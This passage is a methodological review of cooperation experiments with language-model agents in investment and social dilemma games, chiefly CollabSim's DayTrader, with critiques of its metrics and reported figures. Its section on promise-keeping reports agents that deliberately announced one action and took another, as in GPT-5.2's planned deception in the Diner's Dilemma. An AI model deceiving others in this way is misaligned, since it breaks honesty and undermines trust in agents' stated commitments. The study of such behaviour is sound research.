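The stakes and instructions also differ. Bos and colleagues paid people according to their earnings but do not report telling them to pursue personal profit, an instruction CollabSim gives its agents. Theory offers little help in correcting for these differences. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain people's behavior. The self-interest account predicted the wrong direction for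 the effect of monetary stakes and left out influential factors such as the content of the instructions.

The players are also poorly matched, since CollabSim's invented profiles range from students to retired people, while the people in these experiments were mostly students. The 2002 experiment offers no comparison for groups of six and nine. Rocco's groups had six members but played a different dilemma, and the mixed evidence on group size makes it risky to extrapolate from groups of three.

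For a better baseline, researchers could have people play CollabSim's version of DayTrader by text, in groups of all three sizes, with the same instructions and bonus and with pay based on their final balance. They would need new players even for the original rules, because people who grew up with text messages might cooperate more in a chatroom than the students did in 2002. The platform Yao and colleagues built could run this experiment.

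## How is cooperation measured, and when do the measures disagree?

People and agents are also harder to compare because studies measure cooperation differently. Bos and colleagues added up what each group of people earned, while Chen and colleagues counted how often agents chose the pool. The table defines the main measures for investment games. DayTrader researchers have not used the last two, but both help in interpreting the others.

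| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | number of group investments ÷ number of all investments |
| Share contributed | money put in the pool ÷ all money invested |
| Average pool size | money put in the pool ÷ number of rounds |
| Net return | final balance − starting balance, averaged over players |
| Total group payoff | sum of all players' payoffs |
| Defection rate | rounds in which someone invests less than they expect of a partner ÷ all rounds |
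| Promises kept | announcements the player then follows ÷ all announcements |
| Share of possible gain | (actual − all-private) ÷ (all-group − all-private) |

The terms in the last row are average net returns: what the players made, what they would have made by always investing privately, and what they would have made by always using the pool.

CollabSim reports the cooperation rate, the average pool size and the agents' average wealth. Chen and colleagues list the last metric as "net return" but call it "wealth" in their results. If wealth means the final balance, it includes the $200 each agent started with.

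In the 2002 human game, total group payoff and the share of tokens contributed are equivalent measures of cooperation, because each token added to the pool raised the group's total by one.

Scissors and colleagues consider defections a more sensitive measure of trust than earnings. Before each investment, they asked both partners how much they expected the other to invest, and counted a defection if either then invested less than the other had expected. If one partner in a fully cooperative pair holds back two tokens, the pair's earnings for the round fall only from 360 tokens to 358, but the round counts as a defection. But two partners who invest nothing and expect nothing from each other never defect. Defections can't be counted this way from CollabSim's logs, because the program prompts agents with only a general question about what the others are trying to do, and only after they have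 acted.

### A worked example

Suppose three groups, each with three agents, play ten rounds without a bonus. In the cautious group, every agent puts $15 in the pool each round. The $45 triples to $135, so each agent gets back $45 and gains $30 a round. In the mixed group, every agent puts $100 in the pool in five rounds, gaining $200 each time, and invests $100 privately in the other five, gaining $100 each time. In the private group, every agent invests $100 privately in all ten rounds.

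| | Cautious group | Mixed group | Private group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Share contributed | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Average pool size | $45 | $150 | $0 |
| Net return per agent | $300 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Share of possible gain, at $100 a round | −70% | 50% | 0% |

The cautious group has the highest cooperation rate and the lowest net return. Its share of the possible gain is negative because its agents would have earned more by investing $100 privately every round. That share depends on the stake used in the comparison, and would be 100% if $15 were the most an agent could invest.

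The measures disagree here only because the amounts invested differ. If every agent invests the same amount s in every round, and a fraction c of the investments goes to the pool, the average net return per round is s × (1 + c). The cooperation rate, the share contributed and the share of possible gain then all equal c.

CollabSim agents choose their own stakes, and in one case the measures disagreed. In groups of three Llama 4 Maverick agents, the theory-informed agents sent 82.9% of their investments to the pool, compared with 61.2% for the persona-based agents. However, the theory-informed agents had a smaller average pool ($158 versus $201) and finished with less money ($3,873 each versus $5,267). Their page of advice seems to have made them choose the pool more often but put less money in it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of public goods games with rewards and punishments,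 lists average contributions next to payoffs, which makes this kind of disagreement easier to spot.

### How much counts as cooperating?

When players can contribute any amount, a yes-or-no measure of cooperation needs a threshold. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) counts any contribution above zero as cooperation. In its game, four participants receive 20 credits each per period, and every credit in the shared project pays 0.4 credits to each of them. If all four contribute a single credit, the cooperation rate is 100%. Leaving aside the game's punishment stage, each participant then has 20.6 credits, which is 5% of the way from the 20 they would have if nobody contributed to the 32 they would have if everyone contributed everything.

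*The Memory Curse* (2026) applies the opposite rule, counting only the strictly cooperative action. The choice of rule makes no difference in its public goods game, where a player contributes one point or nothing. But the paper also uses the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players choose among four claims and each gains by claiming slightly less than the other. There, a claim just short of the cooperative one counts the same as the least cooperative claim. A person in the 2002 DayTrader experiment who put 15 of their 30 tokens in the pool would count as not cooperating at all under this strict rule, but as fully cooperative under the other.

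The share contributed avoids this problem, but it can be misleading when players' money accumulates. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents start with 10 tokens each and decide in every round what share of their current wealth to contribute to a pool that triples. If all of them always contribute half, their wealth doubles each round, and each agent's contribution grows from 5 tokens in round 1 to 2,560 in round 10. An average of the shares gives the decisions in those two rounds the same weight.

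### Details that change the numbers

Chen and colleagues define average pool size as the agents' average combined contribution per round, but their figures don't seem to follow this definition. For three persona-based GPT-5.5 agents, they report a cooperation rate of 3.5% and an average pool of $50. Three agents can make at most 90 investments in 30 rounds, so 3.5% is about three group investments. If each investment was limited to $100, the agents put no more than $300 in the pool over the game, or $10 a round.

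The most likely explanation is that the average leaves out rounds in which the pool was empty. If so, three agents who each put $50 in the pool once, in different rounds, would produce the published figure. Their pool would average $5 over all 30 rounds.

The $100 limit is uncertain, because some CollabSim groups earned more than it would allow. But another result leads to the same explanation and does not depend on that limit. Nine persona-based Qwen3.6 agents had a cooperation rate of 0.4% and also an average pool of $50. Nine agents can make at most 270 investments in 30 rounds, so if these figures come from a single session, only one investment went to the pool. That investment would have had to be $1,500 for the pool to average $50 per round. A single investment of $50 is much more plausible, given that these agents finished with an average of $3,315. A published pool of $50 may therefore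 come from a group that almost never cooperated.

Idle turns can also distort the cooperation rate. CollabSim allows agents to do nothing, and the DayTrader prompt tells them to return an empty list of actions if they see no beneficial one. The rate covers only investments, so an agent that puts money in the pool once and sits out the other 29 rounds has a cooperation rate of 100%. If idle turns counted as failures to cooperate, its rate would be 3.3%. The GPT-5.5 group probably had a few idle turns, because its published rate of 3.5% matches three group investments out of 85 or 86, while three out of 90 would be 3.3%.

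Average wealth has a different problem because it includes the bonus. CollabSim pays out about $2,610 in bonuses over a session whether or not anyone cooperates, which is $870 per agent in a group of three and $290 in a group of nine. So agents who always invest privately will finish $580 poorer on average in the larger group, even if they stake the same amounts. The bonus cancels out of the share of possible gain if all three terms include it.

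The human results are similarly ambiguous, because Bos and colleagues' chart of average payoffs may cover either 25 rounds or all 30. They excluded the first five rounds, and in the remaining 25 a group could earn at most 7,200 tokens, including bonuses, but the chart's axis extends to 8,000. The top of the chart may just be empty space, or the chart may include the first five rounds, which would raise the maximum to 8,640. A payoff of 7,000 tokens would mean that a group contributed 91% of its tokens over 25 rounds, but only 39% over 30.

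### What averages hide

Even a well-defined average can be the same for groups that behave very differently. Consider three groups of three agents who stake $100 in each of 30 rounds, again without a bonus:

- In the exploited group, two agents always use the pool and the third always invests privately.
- In the rotating group, two agents use the pool in each round, and they take turns to be the one who invests privately.
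- In the collapsing group, all three agents use the pool for 20 rounds and then invest privately for the last 10.

All three groups have a cooperation rate of 66.7%, an average pool of $200, an average net return of $5,000 and a 66.7% share of the possible gain. But in the exploited group, the free rider makes $9,000 and the two contributors make $3,000 each, the same as if nobody had cooperated. In the other two groups, every agent makes $5,000. Reporting each agent's return would reveal the exploitation, and reporting the cooperation rate for each round would reveal the collapse. If the researchers left out rounds with an empty pool, the collapsing group's average pool would rise to $300, and it would look like the most cooperative of the three.

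Neither of these additions shows whether an agent's cooperation depends on what its partners do. *SODE* (2026) proposes two measures for this. The first is the agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate partners, who try to gain at the agent's expense. The difference is zero for an agent that always cooperates or always defects. The second is how far the agent's cooperation falls after a partner betrays it. An agent with a high cooperation rate and no such fall is easy to exploit.

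Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tried to identify the strategy behind an agent's moves. They trained a classifier on simulated two-player games between four textbook strategies, including unconditional cooperation and tit for tat, and then applied it to games between language models. If both players cooperate in every round, unconditional cooperation and tit for tat produce identical moves, so no method can tell them apart until a partner defects. Huynh and colleagues therefore also used fixed rules to label each record of moves with every strategy that fits it.

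Measures of agreement between agents can also be misleading. In a three-player public goods game, Huynh and colleagues tracked how often the agents made different choices. By the tenth round, Mistral Large agents hardly ever differed, because nearly all of them had stopped contributing. Chen and colleagues measured how similar agents were in their plans and their descriptions of the game, and found that in DayTrader this similarity increased with group size. After reading the logs, Chen and colleagues attributed the increase to agents converging on private investment because they feared exploitation.

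### Keeping promises is not the same as cooperating

DayTrader's discussions are free-form, so researchers who want to count broken promises must first decide which messages were promises. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having five agents, in each of ten rounds, state a private plan, announce an action publicly and then act. An agent breaks its promise whenever its action differs from its announcement, and the share of promises kept is 100% minus the percentage broken.

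The rate of broken commitments can be a poor measure of cooperation, as two of their groups show. Both played the Diner's Dilemma, in which a table splits the bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order the expensive dish although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their commitments and Llama 4 Maverick agents 98.4%. The GPT-5.2 agents kept ordering the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each per round, which is what the game pays when nobody cooperates. The Llama agents broke their commitments by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and they earned 2.99, just short of the 3.00 that mutual cooperation pays.

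The opposite combination is also possible, since a DayTrader group that agrees to invest privately and does so keeps every promise while contributing nothing.

An average rate of broken promises also doesn't show when agents broke them or whether they had planned to. In Shi and colleagues' public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke nearly all their commitments in the first round, but no more than about a tenth by the end. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke between 83% and 91% in every round. The agents' private plans help show whether an agent was lying or changed its mind. In the Diner's Dilemma, over 96% of GPT-5.2's broken commitments matched a plan to announce one thing and do another. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one player has to bear a cost or everyone loses, only 4.5% did. Shi and colleagues caution that these written plans may not reflect the process that produced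 the action.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by four of the same researchers, sorts broken promises by who gains from them. It tested nine models on six games, each played once. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The study classes a broken promise as selfish if it benefits the agent and harms the group, altruistic if it does the reverse, win-win if it benefits the agent without harming the group, and sabotaging if it benefits neither. In a public goods game, a broken promise that benefits the agent always harms the group. But an agent that announces two tokens and contributes five has also broken its promise, and it raises the overall rate as much as an agent that contributes less than it announced.

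The experimenters assigned the announcements behind the 56.6% figure so that every model would have the same opportunities to deviate. An agent may give less weight to an announcement it did not choose, so the figure isn't a good estimate of how often the models would break promises they had made in a DayTrader discussion.

### Which answer counts as correct?

Researchers also have to decide whether cooperation is what a good player should do. In one early benchmark, it counted as a mistake. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games for groups of agents. In its public goods game, ten agents can each contribute up to 20 tokens in each of 20 rounds. The pool doubles and all ten share it equally, so an agent gets back only a fifth of each token it contributes. Huang and colleagues took zero as the optimal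 contribution and calculated the raw score as

total contributions ÷ (number of agents × number of rounds)

They then rescaled it so that 100 is the best score and higher contributions lower it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100, so its agents contributed nothing. Each agent kept 20 tokens a round, but would have had 40 if they had all contributed everything. GPT-3.5 scored 41.2 in the run that Huang and colleagues describe in detail. They attribute the low score to its agents cooperating and putting the collective benefit above their own. Asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step raised its score by 14.9 points, because it became more likely to recognise free riding as the optimal strategy. The same change would count as a fall in cooperation under CollabSim's measure.

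GAMA-Bench's scoring is defensible. Huang and colleagues wanted to test decision-making, and the game's Nash equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, meaning that no player can then gain by changing only their own choice. Some of the contributions also seem to have been mistakes. GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts when the pool paid nothing back, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that it did not understand the rules. A high cooperation rate from such a model would be weak evidence of its willingness to help others.

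But the equilibrium is a questionable standard for identical agents that play repeatedly, since a group with a perfect score earns half of what it could. The scores are also hard to interpret as selfishness. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.2 in the public goods game, where the equilibrium choice is to contribute nothing, and 0.9 in the Diner's Dilemma, where it is to order the expensive dish. The model looks selfish in the first game and cooperative in the second. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to caution about spending money, which would explain them even if the model ignored the other players.

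Some later work gives both standards. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists the Nash equilibrium and the best outcome for the group separately in its specifications for public goods games. *CoopEval* (2026) colours its payoff charts relative to a player's payoffs at the Nash equilibrium and under full cooperation. For DayTrader, the share of possible gain similarly sets universal private investment at 0% and full cooperation at 100%.

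## How do language-model agents invest?

In CollabSim's version of DayTrader, most agents given only a persona invested almost entirely for themselves. When given a page of advice on collaboration, some groups put most of their investments into the pool, including groups of Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents at all three group sizes. GPT-5.5 agents hardly used the pool under any conditions. These results probably come from a single session for each combination of model, agent design and condition, so some of the differences could easily be due to chance.

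### What the prompt tells the agents

Agents of both designs receive the same game instructions. These describe how each kind of investment pays but don't state that everyone earns more if they all use the pool, so the agents have to work that out.

Chen and colleagues tell agents to maximise their own balance and to base their decisions on their persona, past dealings and what the others have done. Agents may use the discussions to coordinate, negotiate or exchange information. Chen and colleagues also ask them to consider earlier agreements when they write messages, but don't require them to keep those agreements.

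According to the prompt, there are six discussions, the last after round 30, when no investments remain. But Chen and colleagues mention only the discussions after rounds 5, 10 and 15 in their description of the set-up, so it is not certain that all six took place.

Agents must also write casually, avoid repeating themselves and behave like a real participant. These instructions resemble those Yao and colleagues wrote for Shape Factory sessions in which five agents played with one person. In early tests, their agents wrote too formally, repeated messages and lost track of conversations, so the team revised the prompt to make the agents believable partners. CollabSim's groups contain only agents, so there is no person to convince. Yao and colleagues also told their agents that they would "cooperate and compete", whereas the DayTrader prompt describes an investment game and includes an instruction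 to act like someone seeking personal profit.

The personas add some randomness. The program draws the demographic details under rules that keep the combination plausible, and independently sets each personality trait to high or low. GPT-5.5 then writes the profile, regardless of which model will play the part. One published sample describes an anxious, agreeable manager who avoids conflict and accepts deadlines they know they will miss. An agent with that persona might go along with whatever its partners propose. If high and low are equally likely, on average one in eight three-agent groups will consist entirely of disagreeable agents. Chen and colleagues do not report which personas each group had, or whether they used the same ones for every model.

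The theory-informed agents receive a page of advice under a heading about improving their "collaborativeness", and its first line concerns what to do in collaborative tasks. So these agents read that they should pursue personal profit and also that they are collaborating. If they cooperate more, the cause could be the advice on sharing information and checking understanding, or the suggestion that the game is a joint effort. A third design with only the heading and the first line would help separate the two.

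### Groups of three

The table shows the cooperation rate for each model and design.

| Model and agent design | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, persona-based | 61.2% | 63.7% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, theory-informed | 82.9% | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, persona-based | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, theory-informed | 56.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, persona-based | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
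| GPT-5.5, theory-informed | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, persona-based | 0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, theory-informed | 83.1% | 83.8% | 64.3% |

In groups of three agents given only personas, Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that contributed much to the pool. People who played by text chat in the 2002 experiment by Bos and colleagues seem to have contributed far more than the other three models, although they had a weaker bonus and no instruction to seek profit.

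The advice greatly increased cooperation among Qwen3.6 and Claude agents, and raised it by about 22 percentage points among Llama 4 agents. Chen and colleagues conclude that it increased cooperation for every model in these groups, but the rate for GPT-5.5 rose only from 3.5% to 3.7%. A session has at most 90 investments, so moving one private investment to the group pool would raise the rate by at least 1.1 points. If each figure comes from one session, the GPT-5.5 agents may have made the same number of group investments with and without the advice, and slightly fewer private ones with it.

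The three highest rates in the table are 82.9%, 83.1% and 83.8%. A group would score 83.3% if every agent invested privately in the five rounds before the first discussion and in the pool for the remaining 25. One missed investment in that pattern is enough to produce either of the Claude figures. With three agents, 74 group investments out of 89 give 83.1%, and with six agents, 150 out of 179 give 83.8%.

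This suggests that the Claude groups agreed to cooperate when they could first talk and kept to the agreement through round 30, the last round, when nobody could punish a defector. But groups that cooperated for 25 rounds and then invested privately for the last five would have the same rate. Chen and colleagues do not report cooperation by round, which would distinguish the two cases.

### Groups of six and nine

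In larger groups, only the theory-informed Claude agents still sent most of their investments to the pool. The share they sent was no lower with six agents than with three, despite the lower marginal return, but it fell to 64.3% with nine.

Cooperation among the theory-informed Qwen3.6 agents fell from 56.8% in the group of three to zero in both larger groups. For Llama 4, the advice raised cooperation in the group of three, lowered it from 63.7% to 15.4% in the group of six, and raised it from zero to 13.2% in the group of nine. There is no obvious reason why the same page of text would help, then hurt, then help again as the group grows, and chance variation between sessions is a simpler explanation.

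Chen and colleagues observe that, for all four models, theory-informed agents cooperated less in groups of nine than in groups of three. The lower marginal return could be the cause, rather than group size itself. The persona-based agents provide little evidence on group size because three of the four models already had cooperation rates at or near zero in groups of three, which left almost no room for a fall.

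### What the agents earned

The next table gives each group's average wealth in dollars. The last two rows are benchmarks that assume every agent stakes $100 in every round and the program pays all 29 bonuses.

| Model and agent design | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, persona-based | 5,267 | 9,685 | 2,636 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, theory-informed | 3,873 | 3,672 | 3,519 |
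| Qwen3.6-35B, persona-based | 3,850 | 3,233 | 3,315 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, theory-informed | 5,453 | 3,386 | 3,217 |
| GPT-5.5, persona-based | 2,803 | 2,150 | 1,997 |
| GPT-5.5, theory-informed | 2,737 | 2,216 | 2,075 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, persona-based | 3,436 | 3,326 | 3,252 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, theory-informed | 5,143 | 13,402 | 15,005 |
| Benchmark: all invest privately | 4,070 | 3,635 | 3,490 |
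| Benchmark: all use the pool | 7,070 | 6,635 | 6,490 |

The persona-based Qwen3.6 and Claude agents finished between 5% and 16% below the private benchmark. They invested privately almost every time, so they must have missed some rounds or staked less than $100. The Claude agents' average total fell from $3,436 in groups of three to $3,252 in groups of nine, entirely because each agent's share of the bonus was smaller. Excluding the starting $200 and an equal share of the bonuses, their average earnings rose from $2,366 to $2,762.

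Among the theory-informed groups of three, Claude agents cooperated most, sending 83.1% of their investments to the pool, but they finished with $5,143, less than the $5,453 of the Qwen3.6 agents, who sent 56.8%. If 0% is what a group earns when everyone invests privately and 100% is what it earns under full cooperation, the Qwen3.6 group reached 46% and the Claude group 36%. The Llama 4 group, whose pool was small, finished with slightly less than it would have earned if everyone had invested privately.

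GPT-5.5 agents had the lowest average wealth of any model at all three group sizes, with either design. Their low cooperation rate cannot explain this on its own. Agents can reach the private benchmark without cooperating, by investing $100 privately in every round, yet the six theory-informed GPT-5.5 agents finished $1,419 below it.

Missed turns could account for nearly all of that shortfall. In one session, six agents have a total of 180 chances to invest. If the published 1.0% rate of group investment comes from a single session, the agents must have made one group investment out of 96 to 105 investments, because even two out of 180 would be 1.1%. They would then have missed 42% to 47% of their chances, which at $100 a time would cost each agent an average of $1,250 to $1,400.

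The nine theory-informed GPT-5.5 agents show a similar pattern. In a single session, a rate of 0.6% means one group investment out of 154 to 181 investments in total. The agents could have made 270, so they would have missed about a third or more of their chances to invest.

Chen and colleagues do not discuss missed turns. The agents may have chosen to do nothing, or the program may have rejected invalid actions. Doing nothing is a strange choice for an agent that wants to maximise its balance, since a private investment is certain to double. GPT-5.5's results therefore aren't simply evidence of an agent skilfully pursuing its own profit at the group's expense. If the rates instead combine several sessions, the agents may have invested every time and staked about half of what they could.

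### Averages that the published rules do not explain

Three groups finished with more than a $100 limit would allow, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. The groups were six persona-based Llama 4 agents, six theory-informed Claude agents, and nine theory-informed Claude agents.

The published pool sizes make larger stakes an unlikely explanation. The six Claude agents had an average pool of $300. Even if the pool was that large in all 30 rounds, tripling it would have earned each agent only $3,000 over the session. The starting money and an equal share of the bonuses would have brought each agent's total to $3,635.

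The remaining $9,767 per agent would have to come from private investments. At a cooperation rate of 83.8%, the six agents could have made at most 29 of these in one session, so the average investment would have to be about $2,000. It seems very unlikely that agents who together put an average of $300 in the pool would privately invest $2,000 at a time.

The program may instead have paid out more than the rules allow. For example, if it always divided the tripled pool by three, even in larger groups, each of six agents would receive twice what it should. This could produce the Llama 4 figure, but not the six-agent Claude figure. With an average pool of $300, each Claude agent would receive $9,000 from it over 30 rounds. Even if the program also failed to deduct agents' stakes, and every private investment was $100, each would finish with about $10,600.

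The group of three Claude agents has a milder version of the problem. Their average wealth of $5,143 is below the $7,070 maximum, but their average pool of $150 can account for at most $4,070 of it. The rest would require private investments of about $215 each. The average pool may therefore be wrong, or Chen and colleagues may have calculated it in a way they do not describe.

Chen and colleagues also give two conflicting figures for the average wealth of six theory-informed Llama 4 agents, $3,672 in their results table and $5,260 in their discussion. Both are well below the $9,685 for the persona-based agents, so the persona-based agents were wealthier on average either way. The size of the gap depends on which figure is correct, and the $9,685 is itself one of the unexplained averages.

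These problems affect one of the main conclusions about the models. Chen and colleagues call Claude's performance on DayTrader exceptional because it was the only model whose returns kept rising with group size. Those returns came from the theory-informed agents and were $5,143, $13,402 and $15,005, but two of these amounts should be impossible with a $100 limit. The average wealth of the persona-based Claude agents fell slightly as the group grew. The cooperation rates are better evidence for Claude because they depend on which investment the agents chose, not on what the program paid.

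### What the agents reported thinking

Chen and colleagues derived a confidence score for how well an agent thought it understood the shared task from its answers to questions asked after each action. They measured how similar the answers were using a language model that converts each text to a list of numbers.

Confidence was higher in groups of nine than in groups of three for seven of the eight combinations of model and design, and the same for the other. The increases were small, at most 0.05, and most scores were between 0.8 and 0.93. Averaged over all eight combinations, though, confidence was highest in groups of six.

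Chen and colleagues attribute the more similar answers in larger groups to agents converging on private investment, as happened in one session. An agent noted that the others had confirmed they were putting private investments first. They considered the guaranteed doubling "too reliable to risk on the group pot". These agents understood each other well, and their discussion helped them settle on the outcome that was worse for everyone.

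A team that scored its agents only on mutual understanding could therefore rate such a group highly. For example, the advice raised the confidence of GPT-5.5 agents in groups of three from 0.77 to 0.90, one of the largest changes in the experiment, but hardly changed their cooperation rate.

However, confident agents do not always invest privately. The nine theory-informed Claude agents were about as confident as the nine persona-based ones (0.86 compared with 0.85), but they sent 64.3% of their investments to the pool, while the persona-based agents sent 0.8%. Most of the persona-based groups almost never cooperated, even at the start, so their cooperation had little room to fall as confidence rose.

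Chen and colleagues do not explain how they obtained a confidence rating, and none of the three published questions asks for one. The similarity scores may be high partly because all the agents were describing the same simple game. DayTrader had the highest average similarity of CollabSim's four tasks, at 0.894, and Chen and colleagues point out that its agents repeatedly choose between only two kinds of investment. Two agents can also describe the same choice in similar words and still choose differently. Scoring two agents known to have opposite plans would show how much of the 0.894 reflects real agreement.

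Chen and colleagues also report that confidence rose during a session, and that groups of six became confident more slowly than the others. They suggest that smaller groups may face more uncertainty early on. That explanation doesn't fit their results, because the groups of three were even smaller and did not have the same slow start.

### Whether the results can rank the models

Chen and colleagues do not report how many sessions they ran for each combination, and they give no error bars or significance tests for these results. Results from the other tasks suggest that they ran only one session per combination. In Hidden Profile, which has three agents, every published voting accuracy is zero, one third, two thirds or 100%. In Shape Factory, the share of agents who completed their orders is always a whole number of agents divided by the group size. A single session can produce only such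 fractions, whereas averages over several sessions would probably include others.

A session with three agents contains up to 90 investments, but they are not independent. The agents respond to one another, so an early defection or a persuasive message can change what the whole group does for the rest of the game. In a comparison of models, each session is therefore closer to one observation than to 90. Bos and colleagues had 14 to 16 groups of people for each communication channel they compared.

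Results from one session per combination can easily be misleading. If half of a model's groups settled into cooperation and half into private investment regardless of advice, comparing one session with the advice to one without it would show a large difference half the time. The same kind of chance variation could explain why Llama 4's persona-based agents cooperated in more than 60% of their investments in two group sizes and never in the third.

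The evidence that the advice affected Claude is stronger, because all three theory-informed groups used the pool heavily and all three persona-based groups almost never did. If the advice made no difference and each group had the same chance of settling into cooperation, the probability of this pattern would be at most 1 in 64. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because Claude is the clearest case of four models, and the probability that at least one of the four would show such a pattern by chance could be as high as about 1 in 16. The advice had much less effect on Claude when the program limited how often agents could send messages.

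GPT-5.5's low cooperation rate is also fairly well supported, since it did not exceed 3.7% in any of six groups. Another GPT-5.5 group with the same prompt and payoffs would probably use the pool very little. It is much less clear how Llama 4 and Qwen3.6 would compare in a second set of sessions.

In DayTrader's groups of three, the two models with openly available weights, Llama 4 and Qwen3.6, finished with the most money when the agents had only personas. With the advice, Qwen3.6 finished first, ahead of Claude. These results do not fit Chen and colleagues' conclusion that proprietary models generally lead or tie with the best across CollabSim's four tasks. Chen and colleagues also describe CollabSim's measurements as stable, but judging stability requires repeating the measurements.

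## What does discussion between rounds change?

In CollabSim's groups of three, Claude agents with the page of advice sent 83.1% of their investments to the pool when they could message freely, and 6.7% when the program restricted their messages. Economists call messages like these cheap talk, because they cost nothing to send and the sender can go back on them without penalty.

Cheap talk can still affect what players do. A player who is willing to contribute if the others do can learn that they intend to. Players can also make promises, which some keep even when breaking them would earn them more. After a defection, players can discuss the matter to work out who was responsible and how to continue. But a player can also promise to contribute, wait for the others to do so, and invest privately.

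*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) distinguishes talk that reduces uncertainty about a partner's future moves from talk that reduces uncertainty about past ones. The second kind helps only when players cannot see each other's moves clearly. In the human version of DayTrader, players could tell from a small pool that somebody had held back but not who, so talk about past moves was useful to them. Chen and colleagues describe the actions in CollabSim's version as mutually observable, so its agents have less use for such talk.

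### When a promise is worth keeping

The effect of talk should depend on whether players gain by keeping their word. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of talk in a stag hunt, a standard coordination game. Each of four agents chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each scores 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters score nothing and each hare hunter scores 3. An agent that expects the other three to hunt the stag scores most by joining them, so it gains by keeping a promise to do so.

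In a social dilemma such as DayTrader, by contrast, a player earns more in that round by breaking a promise to contribute, even if the others keep theirs. But repetition can make a dilemma more like a stag hunt. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, two players score 30 points each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect, while a lone defector scores 37 and the partner nothing. Each round has an 80% chance of leading to another. If both players respond to any defection by never cooperating again, neither gains by defecting as long as that chance is at least 35%. But if each expects the other always to defect, defecting is the best reply. Talk can help them settle on mutual cooperation instead. This reasoning is weaker in DayTrader because players know which round is last, although Kreps and colleagues showed that doubts about a partner's motives can restore it.

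Madmoun and Lahlou's agents played three rounds of the stag hunt. When each agent ran on a different model and could not send messages, none of them hunted the stag. When each could broadcast a single word before choosing, they hunted it 96.7% of the time. In groups of two pairs, each pair from the same model family, the one-word message raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%. Agents usually sent "stag". Some sent "together" or "cooperate", which worked less well, perhaps because neither word names an action.

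The prompt for choosing a word also included an instruction to send a message that would help the agents coordinate, and agents in the silent version received no such hint. Part of the rise from zero to nearly 100% may therefore come from the instruction, but an increase that large is hard to explain without the messages.

The same agents also played a public goods game in which they could pay to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, talk raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou say payoffs fell because agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, talk raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. At that multiplier the game is not a dilemma, because each of the four players gets back one token for every token anyone contributes.

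However, the payoffs do not fit the published rules. Full contribution at the higher multiplier should earn each player 800 tokens over ten rounds, but the reported 480 is exactly what a player would earn in six. If the games with talk lasted six rounds and the silent ones lasted ten, agents at the lower multiplier earned about 21 tokens a round with talk and 18 without. Talk would then have raised payoffs per round in both games.

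### What happened when CollabSim restricted messages

CollabSim's restricted condition also used groups of three. Each agent had to wait at least five actions between messages. Everyone in the group received each message sent during a discussion. The table compares this condition with free messaging.

| Model and agent design | Cooperation rate, free | Cooperation rate, restricted | Messages, free | Messages, restricted |
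|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, persona-based | 61.2% | 0% | 31 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, theory-informed | 82.9% | 5% | 24 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, persona-based | 0% | 0% | 68 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, theory-informed | 56.8% | 83.1% | 37 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5, persona-based | 3.5% | 0% | 41 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5, theory-informed | 3.7% | 1.8% | 26 | 18 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, persona-based | 0% | 0% | 22 | 18 |
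| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, theory-informed | 83.1% | 6.7% | 30 | 13 |

Chen and colleagues state that restricting messages lowered cooperation for all four models, but their own figures show no decline for Qwen3.6 under either design. Across the eight combinations of model and design, cooperation fell in five, stayed at zero in two, and rose in one. The rise was among Qwen3.6's theory-informed agents, which cooperated 26 percentage points more often under the restriction and finished with $6,270 each, the most of any group of three. Chen and colleagues mention this improvement when they compare the models.

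The two falls for GPT-5.5 are also very small, at most three investments each if each figure comes from one session. Only the two Llama 4 groups and the theory-informed Claude group had high cooperation rates that then collapsed.

Six of the eight restricted groups sent 18 messages, and the other two sent fewer. Three agents who each speak once in each of six discussions would send 18, so the restriction probably limited each agent to one message per discussion. An agent could then make a proposal or answer one, but not both. This may be why the Llama 4 and Claude groups failed to reach or keep an agreement. The Qwen3.6 group still reached 83.1%, close to the rate for a group that invests privately for five rounds and uses the pool from the first discussion onwards. One message each may be enough if all the agents propose the same thing.

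The amount of talk also seems a poor guide to cooperation. With free messaging, the persona-based Qwen3.6 agents sent 68 messages, more than any other group of three, but never used the pool.

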